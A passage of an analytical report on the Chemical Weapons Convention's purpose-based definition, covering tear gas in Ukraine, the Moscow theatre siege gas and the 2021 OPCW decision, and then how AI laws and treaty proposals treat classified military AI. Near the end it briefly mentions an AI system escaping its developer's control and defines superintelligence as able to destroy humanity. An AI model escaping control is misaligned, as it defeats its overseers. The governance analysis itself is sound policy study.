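The second case is the hardest, because soldiers who cannot use tear gas may shoot and kill the civilians. The paper responds that such cases are rare, that people blinded by gas would struggle to find shelter from gunfire, and that armies could abuse a humanitarian exception. These are reasonable grounds for a simple rule, though the rule might lead to more deaths in a particular battle. The paper's treatment of convoys is less consistent, because it admits that protecting a supply line serves a military objective but calls the connection too remote to count.

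The Senate approved the CWC on the condition that the president not alter or eliminate the order. Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’: authorised at home, banned in war* (2020) notes that the order's examples are not a complete list, and that the treaty's vagueness about law enforcement allowed for the Senate's position. But the condition is only American law, so if gassing fighters behind a human shield is a method of warfare, the order does not make it lawful under the treaty.

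Hostage rescue can count as law enforcement or as warfare. A police team that storms a bank to free hostages is enforcing the law. If the hostage-takers belong to an armed group at war with the government, they may also be enemy combatants, and the proposed rule would then forbid the police to use even tear gas on them. Governments are unlikely to accept that restriction during a siege, and the treaty's text does not clearly require it.

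### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping tear gas on its trenches, which would break Article I(5) on any of these readings. On 1 May 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used riot control agents in Ukraine "as a method of warfare". It also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war* quotes the State Department's view that Russian forces probably wanted to drive Ukrainian troops out of fortified positions. The Kremlin called the charges baseless.

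Dutch and German intelligence services made similar accusations in July 2025, including that Russia was using chloropicrin. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) carries a Reuters report citing Western intelligence findings that soldiers fleeing the gas came out into the open, where Russian forces could fire on them. Tear gas seldom kills by itself, but using it this way makes other weapons deadlier.

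Laboratories working for the OPCW have repeatedly found CS in samples from the front. Free Malaysia Today's *Kyiv urges ‘decisive action’ after report on banned chemical weapons* (2024) covered the first confirmation, in November 2024. The French Foreign Ministry's *Ukraine* (2025) describes a second OPCW report, from February 2025, which confirmed a riot control agent in three incidents in October 2024, one near the village of Marivka and two near Illinka.

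These results show which chemical was in the samples but not who released it. Tarabrin, Russia's representative at the OPCW, stressed this in September 2026. According to the Russian news site Vesti, he said that OPCW experts had visited Ukraine four times and still not named a culprit, and he questioned their honesty. He was right that the OPCW had not assigned blame, but that is not evidence of Russian innocence, because the experts were there to give technical help at Ukraine's request, not to identify the attacker.

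Ukraine tried to fill this gap with its own investigation of an attack near Illinka on 20 September 2024. The OPCW circulated the report at Ukraine's request, and Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls it the first to link the use of CS to the Russian military. The investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a tear-gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Ukrainian prosecutors then named the commander of a Russian air assault regiment as a suspect. They accuse him of planning gas attacks in which his forces dropped at least seven grenades on border guards, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal.

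On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents and asked for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* (Fenbert, 2026) also reports that the OPCW had found Ukraine's methods consistent with its technical standards. That makes the samples more credible, but it is not an OPCW finding against Russia.

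Tarabrin claimed that the 79-page report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). According to Sputnik, Russia also accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and has asked the OPCW to send experts to Russia to help investigate.

Other evidence supports this video, which on its own could have been forged. The UK (2024) told the OPCW that a reporter for the Russian state broadcaster RT had presented footage of Russian forces dropping a "gas grenade" on Ukrainian troops that May. UK Defence Journal's *UK addresses Russian use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* reports that a British minister has referred to Russia's "public admission" of using riot control agents. Together with the laboratory results, this evidence makes Russia's blanket denial hard to believe.

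The scale is much less certain. Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW it had recorded more than 9,905 cases by June 2025 and 2,591 soldiers had sought medical care. By November 2026 its count had risen to about 14,000. These are Ukraine's own figures, and its 2025 statement acknowledged that the great majority of cases involved munitions of unspecified types. OPCW laboratories have tested samples from only a few of these cases.

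The public evidence on chloropicrin is weaker than that on CS, since it comes mainly from governments and their intelligence services, while the OPCW's laboratory findings concern CS. But chloropicrin is the simpler case legally. It is on Schedule 3, so it cannot be a riot control agent under Article II(7), and even under Ledogar's reading it would be a chemical weapon if soldiers used it to choke an enemy. Its ordinary use as a pesticide is a peaceful purpose, but that exemption does not cover using it to kill soldiers or drive them out.

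Russia has contested the facts and has not relied on the exemption for law enforcement in its defence. The exemption would not help it, because Ukrainian soldiers in a trench are enemy combatants, and firing on them as they leave is combat. The competing readings would matter more if inspectors found tear-gas grenades in a regiment's depot before anyone had used them, because the grenades could already be chemical weapons only under the reading of Chayes and his colleagues. Ukraine's 2025 statement relied on Article I(5) for the grenades it identified, so Ukraine did not have to prove why Russian units had held them.

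## May police use drugs that incapacitate?

Unlike tear gas, which makes people want to leave, an incapacitating agent acts on the brain or nervous system and can make them unable to leave. In October 2002 Russian forces used such an agent on a theatre full of hostages, and much of the argument over whether the CWC's law-enforcement exemption covers these drugs goes back to that case.

### The Moscow theatre siege

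On the evening of 23 October more than 40 armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow during a musical. They held over 900 people for three days, placed 18 suicide bombers among the hostages and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on 26 October the security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011). When the bombers lost consciousness, a special squad stormed the building and shot most of them where they lay, and no bomb went off.

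More than 730 hostages came out alive. Russian investigators counted 125 people who died as a result of the assault, roughly one hostage in seven, and five more whom the hostage-takers had shot. The investigators attributed the 125 deaths to a combination of stress, thirst, stale air and the gas, but denied that the gas was a direct cause. The court found it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died almost simultaneously from existing illnesses, and called the gas a primary cause of many of the deaths.

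Poor medical care was another cause. The authorities had prepared for gunshot and blast wounds, and most medics learned about the gas only when they saw its victims. The mass evacuation began at least 80 minutes after the release, so unconscious people went on breathing the drug. Rescuers laid many of them on their backs, a position in which the tongue or vomit could block the airway, and put others on city buses with few or no medics. Naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, ran short. One hospital received 213 victims within half an hour. Most deaths occurred between 8 and 8.30 a.m., so many of those who died must have been alive when they left the hall.

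### Identifying the gas

Four days after the assault, the Russian health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said the gas was a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid that surgeons use as an anaesthetic. He added that the troops had used nothing the CWC prohibits. The government never disclosed the formula, even to its own investigators.

*Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties Reveals Carfentanil* (Riches, Read and colleagues, 2012) describes tests at Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory, on clothing and blood from two British survivors and urine that a third survivor gave five days after the assault. The chemists broke the molecules in each sample into fragments and compared these with the fragments of pure drugs. They found nothing with their first method. With a second, about 50 times as sensitive, they found the opioids carfentanil and remifentanil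 on one survivor's shirt, in a combined amount of less than five billionths of a gram. Surgeons use remifentanil on people, but carfentanil is approved only for sedating animals.

The identification from the shirt is convincing, because several fragments of each drug matched and a fresh piece of the cloth gave the same result. The urine contained a substance that the body probably makes from carfentanil. That result is weaker, since it relied on a single fragment, but it came from a different person and also suggests carfentanil. The blood samples contained no trace of either drug, which is unsurprising because doctors took them at least 12 hours after the release. The chemists could not work out the proportions of the mixture.

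### What the court decided

Survivors and relatives of the dead brought the Finogenov case under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The court accepted the decision to storm the theatre, because the bombs would probably have killed everyone in the hall. It also held that using the gas was not disproportionate, because the gas was not meant to kill, made an explosion less likely, and left the hostages a high chance of survival if the rescue went well.

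The court found that Russia had violated the right to life by carrying out the rescue poorly, and also by failing to investigate it properly. Investigators had not questioned most of the officials who planned the operation, and the crisis team's working papers no longer existed. The damages came to about 1.25 million euros (Odynova, 2011, *Strasbourg Awards Dubrovka Hostages $1.6M*).

The judges declined to decide whether the gas was "lethal force" or a "non-lethal weapon", and they thought they could not assess the dose. Their reasoning on the gas does not mention the CWC, so the judgment does not settle whether the gas was a chemical weapon. They instead cited United Nations principles on police use of force, which encourage governments to develop "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" but also to evaluate them carefully.

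The ruling does, however, complicate the argument of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which relies partly on human rights law to say that police may use almost no chemicals beyond riot control agents. In this case, a leading human rights court allowed the use of another chemical. The court stressed that the siege was exceptional, and it judged the military decisions leniently because the authorities were under great time pressure. A government that planned to use such a gas again would have less excuse for a poor medical response.

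That medical response would have to be very large. The survivors' lawyers told the court that Peru had asked American officials about using a fentanyl gas during its own hostage crisis in 1997. According to the lawyers, the Americans advised against it because Peru would have needed 1,000 doctors on hand for 400 hostages. Peru did not use the gas.

### Why a safe dose is hard to deliver

Police who release a drug into a hall have to choose a single amount for everybody. They cannot do what an anaesthetist does, which is to give the drug to one patient whose weight and medical history are known and watch that patient's breathing throughout.

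A drug's safety margin is the gap between the dose that produces the wanted effect and the dose that does harm. The same opioids that bring sleep and relieve pain also weaken the urge to breathe. A drug's margin can be wide in an operating theatre, where staff can keep the patient's airway open and a ventilator can take over the breathing, but much narrower elsewhere. The Royal Society's *Brain Waves Module 3* (2012), a report by Britain's national academy of sciences, notes that many of the Moscow victims suffocated because of the position in which they had collapsed.

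People in a crowd also inhale very different doses. Suppose a drug kills at ten times the dose that puts someone to sleep. Suppose also that people near a vent inhale five times as much as people at the back, and that the frailest hostage is three times as sensitive to the drug as the fittest gunman. Then an amount just large enough to put that gunman to sleep at the back would give that hostage, if near the vent, 15 times the dose needed for sleep, which is enough to kill. The police cannot solve this by releasing less, because a gunman who stays awake may set off a bomb.

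In Moscow, the dose was too low for some people and too high for others. The Russian government told the court that it had based the amount on an average person's resistance, but some hostages stayed conscious and walked out while others died. *Fentanyl and its derivatives*, a 2024 review, adds that some gunmen were in parts of the building where the concentration was lower and that others put on gas masks.

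The Royal Society concluded that an absolutely safe combination of drug and delivery system was not technically feasible. Better drugs might widen the safety margin, but they would not control how much each person inhaled, how they fell or how soon a doctor reached them. Riches and colleagues thought it "highly improbable" that any chemical could reliably disable opponents in the field without killing a substantial number of people.

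However, "absolutely safe" is a demanding standard for a police weapon, since guns do not meet it either. Defenders of the Moscow operation can argue that the drug should be compared with the other ways of ending the siege, and the court believed that an explosion would have killed far more people. This is a serious argument for using such a drug in a desperate case, but a weaker one for developing and stocking these drugs for general use, because police would then be tempted to use them in situations where they would otherwise have held back. At the theatre, the drug also made the hostage-takers easier to shoot instead of replacing the use of guns.

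Smaller operations may go better. In October 2005 Russian forces reportedly used a "narcotic agent" in Nalchik, in the North Caucasus, against separatists who were holding two women in a shop. Riches and colleagues write that the rescuers revived both women with an antidote. Two casualties are much easier to treat than several hundred, but nobody has identified the drug, so the case is weak evidence that it is safe.

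### Did the exemption cover the gas?

*The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*, a 2025 review, reports that one Russian argument was that the CWC did not prohibit the compounds because they were not lethal. That misstates the treaty, which also covers chemicals that only incapacitate people temporarily, so the gas needed a permitted purpose.

Law enforcement was the permitted purpose most likely to cover the use of the drug. Freeing hostages in the capital is police work by most standards, even though the hostage-takers belonged to a movement that was fighting the Russian army. The purpose was therefore acceptable under the broad reading of the exemption, which lets police use chemicals other than tear gas. It was not acceptable under the narrow reading, which lets them use only riot control agents. An opioid cannot be a riot control agent because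 its effects do not reliably disappear soon after exposure ends.

Even on the broad reading, the type of drug had to suit the task, and a drug that kills one hostage in seven is poorly suited to a rescue. But the test does not specify how many deaths are acceptable, and Russia could reply that the alternative was worse. No OPCW body ruled on the question at the time.

Russian forces had the mixture ready within three days, so someone had almost certainly developed it in advance, and the evidence suggests that the military took an interest before the police did. Riches and colleagues quote a 1994 book by General Antonov, a former director of a military chemical institute, which describes how such drugs would disable troops under attack. Such research broke no treaty in 1994. After the CWC came into force for Russia in December 1997, Russia needed a permitted purpose to keep any remaining stock,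 and it could cite "law enforcement". It did not have to tell other members what it held, because governments declare only the chemicals they keep for riot control.

The Royal Society found that most CWC members had made no public statement on whether the law enforcement exemption covered incapacitating agents, and that those that had spoken disagreed widely. In December 1992 Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, indicated to Parliament that riot control agents were the only toxic chemicals allowed for law enforcement. By 2012 the Royal Society was asking the British government to explain why it appeared to have moved away from that view.

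Other states' silence can matter legally, because the way states apply a treaty may influence how lawyers interpret it. If several governments had acquired these drugs without protest, the broad reading would have become harder to dispute. The ICRC brought 33 government and independent experts to Montreux in March 2010 to discuss what the drugs meant for international law. The Royal Society urged CWC members to settle the drugs' status at the 2013 review conference, but they did not do so until 2021.

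### The 2021 decision

On 1 December 2021, the CWC's members decided at their annual conference that the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). Aerosolised chemicals are spread through the air as a spray or fine particles.

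The decision gives mostly scientific reasons. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had advised that these chemicals differ from riot control agents and can have a very low safety margin when used as aerosols. The Board attributed the low margin to uneven spread, differences between people and the need for a fast effect, which are essentially the problems seen in Moscow. The decision also restates that the types-and-quantities test applies to law enforcement.

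The members' decision means that spraying these drugs no longer counts as law enforcement, one of the purposes permitted under the general purpose criterion. The drugs had always been toxic chemicals. A hospital may still keep opioids for surgery, because the decision leaves every other permitted purpose alone. But a police force that stores the same opioids to spray at a crowd no longer has a permitted purpose for them, so its stock is a chemical weapon even before it is used. Devices specifically designed to release the drugs are also chemical weapons.

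The members adopted only part of the narrow reading. They did not limit police to riot control agents, and they did not address drugs that police might inject or put in food. They also based their understanding on "the current state of scientific and technological progress" and asked the Board to keep reviewing the subject. A government that later claims to have a safe aerosol could argue that the decision no longer has a basis.

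Australia, Switzerland and the United States led a group of 52 sponsoring countries, according to OPCW (2021). The vote was 85 to 10. Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* reports that the American State Department said countries could no longer develop an offensive capability "under the guise of doing so for law enforcement". The headline is misleading because the vote concerned different chemicals from nerve agents such as sarin, which were already banned. France's *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic* (2021) explains more modestly that France voted in favour because it supported dealing with an important question within the CWC.

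Russia voted against the decision. Its representative, Alexander Shulgin, said that it ran counter to the treaty and did not specify which chemicals it covered. He told reporters that there were about 10,000 such substances and that farmers and drug companies used them, according to TASS. The complaint about vagueness has some force, because many chemicals affect the brain at a high enough dose, and a police force may want to know whether a particular product is covered. The concern for farmers and drug companies is much weaker, because the decision applies only to law enforcement.

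### Can a majority settle what a treaty means?

The CWC allows the conference to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of the members that vote, and the vote of 85 to 10 was well above that. But 85 is fewer than half of the 193 members, and nearly a hundred did not vote for or against. An amendment could not have passed, because a single vote against blocks one. The sponsors instead presented the decision as an understanding of words already in the treaty.

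Under the general law of treaties, an agreement among the parties about what a treaty means counts towards its interpretation, but a contested vote is not such an agreement. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice held that resolutions adopted without Japan's support could not be treated as an agreement on the whaling treaty's meaning. Russia can make the same argument about the 2021 decision. *Treating People Like Roaches*, a post on the blog Law in Action, grants that the ten opponents may not feel constrained by the decision.

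The decision still carries a lot of weight. The OPCW's own bodies will probably follow it when they assess a declaration or a complaint. The 85 governments that voted for it would find it very hard to defend a programme of their own. A national court interpreting "law enforcement" now has a clear statement from the treaty's main decision-making body. Russia can no longer claim that nobody has settled the question, and must explain why it thinks the conference is wrong.

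The decision is harder to apply to the gas used in Moscow in 2002. Because it interprets existing words, it could be read as stating what they had always meant, which would make that use unlawful. But the members relied on scientific advice from 2018 and did not mention the siege by name. The advice they quoted does refer to past uses in law enforcement that caused deaths and permanent harm.

### Suspected programmes

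American officials have said that they pushed for the decision partly because they suspected Iran and Russia of working on these drugs for offensive purposes. Their most specific public allegation is that in 2014 Iranian chemists at Imam Hossein University, which has links to the Revolutionary Guards, tried to buy kilograms of a veterinary sedative from Chinese exporters. The stated purpose was research. The officials say that the order amounted to more than 10,000 effective doses and that the chemists' department had little history of medical or veterinary work.

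This case illustrates the types-and-quantities test. The sedative and research on it are lawful, but the amount and the buyer do not fit the explanation. The allegation comes from a hostile government, however, and an attempted purchase does not show that anyone built a weapon. Iran denies having a chemical weapons programme.

The most recent evidence about Russia concerns murder rather than policing. If the five European governments are right about Alexei Navalny's death, someone in Russia killed him with epibatidine, a toxin that chemists had once studied as a painkiller. The 2021 decision would make no difference to such a case, because secretly killing a prisoner did not count as law enforcement even before it.

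Outsiders can also mistake ordinary science for weapons work. *Down the Slippery Slope*, a report on drug research that might be useful for incapacitating weapons, warns that people could "rightly or wrongly" link some of this research to such weapons. Laboratories everywhere study how to make anaesthetics act faster and how to deliver medicines through the lungs. Almost all of them do so to treat patients, so a published paper on either subject is weak evidence of weapons work.

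### Toxins and the BWC

Some incapacitating drugs also fall under the BWC. The Royal Society describes a range of threats from classical poisons, such as nerve agents, to living germs. In the middle are toxins and bioregulators. Bioregulators are natural substances that control sleep, blood pressure and other bodily functions. They are harmless at normal levels but can be extremely toxic in larger amounts. The Society regards both treaties as covering the agents in the middle, which it says include most conceivable incapacitating agents.

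Because the BWC has no exemption for law enforcement, a police force that wanted to disable people with a toxin would have to call this a "peaceful" purpose, perhaps on the grounds that policing is not war. But knocking people out against their will is hardly peaceful in the ordinary sense. The CWC's drafters also listed law enforcement separately from peaceful purposes, which suggests that they did not think one included the other. The CWC provides that nothing in it limits a state's duties under the BWC, so a government cannot use the CWC's law enforcement exemption to escape the BWC's ban.

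A toxin and a synthetic opioid might have the same effect on a crowd, yet before 2021 a government had an arguable case for using the opioid under the CWC and a very poor one for using the toxin under the BWC. The BWC also covers copies of toxins made in a laboratory, but it might not cover a drug that resembles nothing in nature, such as a fentanyl. Although the BWC has the stricter rule, it has no inspectors, so a police laboratory working on a toxin would be less likely to face questions about it. The Royal Society recommended that the bodies responsible for the two treaties coordinate their work on incapacitating agents.

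### The cost of an open-ended purpose

The general purpose criterion depends on the permitted purposes being narrower than the class of things it covers. The CWC limits protective purposes to work directly related to protection, but it sets no comparable limit on "law enforcement". Law enforcement also differs from medicine and industry because police want the drug for the same reason a weapon maker does, its power to disable people. According to the Royal Society, experts convened by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry warned in 2008 that efforts to develop such "non-lethal" weapons would be hard to distinguish from parts of an offensive programme.

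When a purpose is this loosely defined, the limits on police use depend almost entirely on the types-and-quantities test, which works only if governments agree on which types suit the purpose. CWC members had no agreed answer when the Moscow hostages died, and they reached a partial one only 19 years later, by a divided vote. Even now, a police force that wants to deliver a drug by dart can argue that the treaty lets it choose the drug.

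## How do today's AI laws and treaty proposals treat classified work?

The CWC's exemption for police is vague, but the treaty has no exemption for armed forces or intelligence services as such. A defence ministry that holds a nerve agent needs a permitted purpose for it, just as a university does. AI laws in Europe, by contrast, exclude most military and national security work, so a government that secretly builds AI for its army has little or nothing to justify under them.

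### The exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text of Article 2(3) published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

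Like the general purpose criterion, this exclusion depends on purpose, but with the reverse effect, because a military purpose takes a system outside the AI Act. If a ministry adapts a commercial model and uses its copy only to choose targets, the Act no longer covers that copy, though it still covers the civilian original. The Act has no equivalent of the types-and-quantities test, and the ministry does not have to show that its work is defensive or that the model suits a defensive task.

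The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from a compliance company, explains that dual-use systems remain within the Act. A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog adds that national security is hard to separate from public security, and that a future court ruling could bring the exclusion into line with earlier EU case law. These limits matter for a system that soldiers share with the police, but they would have little effect on a laboratory that works only for an intelligence service.

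The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, so the EU had limited power to cover it in the AI Act. The Act's preamble also describes public international law as the better framework for military AI. That law restricts how armies fight, whatever weapons they use, but no treaty yet limits how far a government may go in developing advanced AI.

### The Council of Europe's convention

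The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 contains three exclusions, which the European Commission (2025) summarised when it proposed that the EU join:

- **National defence.** These matters "do not fall within the scope of the Convention" at all.
- **National security.** The convention leaves out this work on the understanding that governments respect human rights law and democratic institutions.
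- **Research and development.** The convention leaves out systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security clause as a "blanket exemption". That description fits the defence clause better, because only the national security clause requires governments to obey the human rights law that binds them. But this condition adds little, since they already had to obey that law.

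The Commission attributes the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps the organisation out of defence. So neither European text is evidence that governments studied military AI and found it safe to exclude. A treaty negotiated elsewhere need not exclude defence. The statute did not require the national security clause, however; the negotiators chose to include it.

### Two ways of writing an exemption

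Suppose an intelligence agency trains a model in a classified data centre to break into other countries' power grids. The AI Act does not apply, because the agency uses the model only for national security. The government does not have to apply the convention's rules either. Neither text would therefore lead anyone to ask whether the agency needed such a powerful model.

A law modelled on the weapons treaties would cover the agency from the start. The agency would have to name a permitted purpose and show that the model was consistent with it. It might succeed, especially if the permitted purposes included something as broad as "national security", but other governments could dispute its justification.

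The European method has a serious argument behind it. Governments could apply the BWC and CWC to their armed forces because they had agreed that nobody should fight with poison or disease. They have made no such decision about AI, which most large armies want. If a treaty covered military AI without prohibiting any military use of it, a purpose test would have nothing to exclude, and the treaty would mostly create paperwork.

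### A limit on training compute

The most detailed proposal for a binding limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join.

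Their draft defines superintelligence by what it can do, much as the CWC defines a toxic chemical. An AI system qualifies if it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, and the authors point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They would have preferred a limit based on capability, but they settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model:

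| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each by 2025.

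A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, as the CWC's Schedules do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after four years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that previously took about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips, though it allows work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days, far quicker than amending the Schedules.

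The draft fully binds governments' own programmes. Each member would promise not to carry out prohibited training and not to let anyone else in its jurisdiction do so. Checks on military and intelligence data centres could be less intrusive, with less physical access for foreign inspectors, but the same limits would apply there. Secrecy would therefore affect only how sites are inspected, as with the CWC's managed access, whereas under the European texts secrecy, or at least the reasons for it, determines whether the law applies.

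Purpose matters much less in the MIRI draft than in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft provides that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", which would apply to a hospital as much as to a missile command. The technical body could authorise exceptions for safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the main limit, but the United States or China could veto them. A waterworks needs no permission from the OPCW to buy chlorine, whereas a developer with a good purpose would need official approval before exceeding the draft's limits.

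Scher and colleagues explain this by discussing the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They argue that such wording is too weak for AI because it would not stop someone from creating a dangerous system by accident. Whether a stock of sarin is dangerous depends largely on what its owner intends to do with it. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the danger would come from the system itself. A well-meaning developer would then be no safer than a hostile one, so an exemption for peaceful purposes would defeat the rule.

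That argument is much weaker for other risks the authors mention, such as cyberattacks and new biological weapons. The user's purpose matters a great deal for those risks, and a compute limit stops useful work along with harmful work. The authors acknowledge that their plan would sacrifice some benefits of AI and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

Relaxing the limit later is one way to recover those benefits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO and asks when they should raise it. He found that none of the existing treaties he surveyed, including the BWC, set out conditions for ending the treaty altogether. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. The BWC has less need of such a clause because it has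 always allowed good uses such as vaccine research. It can therefore be permanent without creating the pressure to lift it that a ban on all uses would.

### Appeals for red lines

Other proposals would ban particular uses or capabilities without limiting the amount of compute. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross "under any circumstances". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW.

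The call is not a draft treaty, and its organisers do not endorse any specific red line. Their examples include handing decisions to launch nuclear weapons to AI, using AI for mass surveillance, and deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Only governments command nuclear weapons, so at least the rule on launch decisions would have to bind state programmes. The call has no general exemption for military work.

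A red-lines agreement would reverse the CWC's default, because it would list what people may not do with AI and leave the rest lawful. A government would not have to defend an unlisted use. Most of the example red lines also concern use or deployment, so a state could build and store a system whose use is forbidden without violating the agreement, just as the Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas but not its production or storage.

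One example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. An intelligence agency could argue that its AI agents were under control. Negotiators might tighten that wording, but as written it would restrain a reckless company better than a disciplined secret programme.

A separate statement from late 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe. It would depend on a system's capability and apply before anyone used the system, so it is closer to the BWC than to the Geneva Protocol. It would not distinguish good purposes from bad ones, and the statement is too short to settle how to define superintelligence or how to check a classified laboratory.

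*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reviews a wider range of ideas, including an international agency and an international monopoly on advanced AI research. The monopoly would be modelled on American plans of 1946 for atomic energy. Legality would depend on who was doing the work, so a national programme would be unlawful whether it was secret or not. The paper warns that such schemes face some of the obstacles that have long troubled plans for international control of atomic energy.

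### What governments are discussing

Official talks are at a much earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
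- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The announcement does not mention military or classified programmes. If "developers" included defence ministries, the third aim would be a large step, because it would give outside experts some access to secret work. But the only developers named are the companies. The term "bad actors" also refers to who people are, and a government is unlikely to count its own intelligence service among them.

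Britain wants this agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations and Chinese ambitions as obstacles. It adds that Britain's first task in the G20 will be to win agreement on technical standards, which would be much less than a treaty.

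In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had started.

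Neither announcement commits either country to limit what it builds. An incident channel could still be useful for classified work, since a government might privately warn a rival about a system that had escaped its control. MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty includes secure channels between officials as an early step, well before negotiated limits on training.

### Has anyone proposed the criterion for AI?

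Some authors have used the CWC as a model, though mostly for its procedures. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) lists the CWC among its sources, along with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article II of that draft would require members to prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession" and use of dangerous AI. The list of forbidden acts resembles Article I of the CWC, and the words "or military" extend the ban to military work, which the European texts leave out. But the draft's central limit is a cap on compute, which applies whatever the developer's purpose.

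MIRI's draft also borrows from the CWC, which its summary cites as a precedent for challenge inspections, dispute settlement and regular review conferences. A suspected state would have five days to answer a question, half the time the CWC allows for clarification. The draft does not adopt the CWC's definition of a weapon.

None of these proposals applies the general purpose criterion itself to AI. If anyone has proposed that elsewhere, it has not influenced the main drafts.

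On autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* argues that negotiators can adapt existing law but that "no single source" offers a complete model. Campaigners usually want a rule about human control, which depends on how a weapon works. The criterion would be an awkward substitute, because a finished weapon that picks its own human targets hardly needs an exemption for peaceful use. Its cameras and navigation software would need one, but a ban that covered every camera by default would be far too broad.

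Cyber law already contains a purpose test for software. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires members to punish people who make or supply programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers, if they intend the programs to be used for such offences. It exempts the authorised testing and protection of computer systems. This test is closer to Britain's 1933 draft on dual-use chemicals than to the CWC, because the tool stays lawful until a prosecutor shows a criminal purpose. The offence covers only people who act "without right", so it does not normally cover a government agency that writes the same program under legal authority.

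## How could the criterion be worded for AI, and what would it catch?

None of the main AI proposals uses the general purpose criterion, but in his 2015 slides on chemical weapons, Zanders briefly considers applying it to another dual-use technology, through a nuclear treaty that would ban all uranium enrichment except for permitted purposes. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bombs use about 90 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* explains that the same technology can produce both, and that governments disagree about whether the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects a right to enrich.

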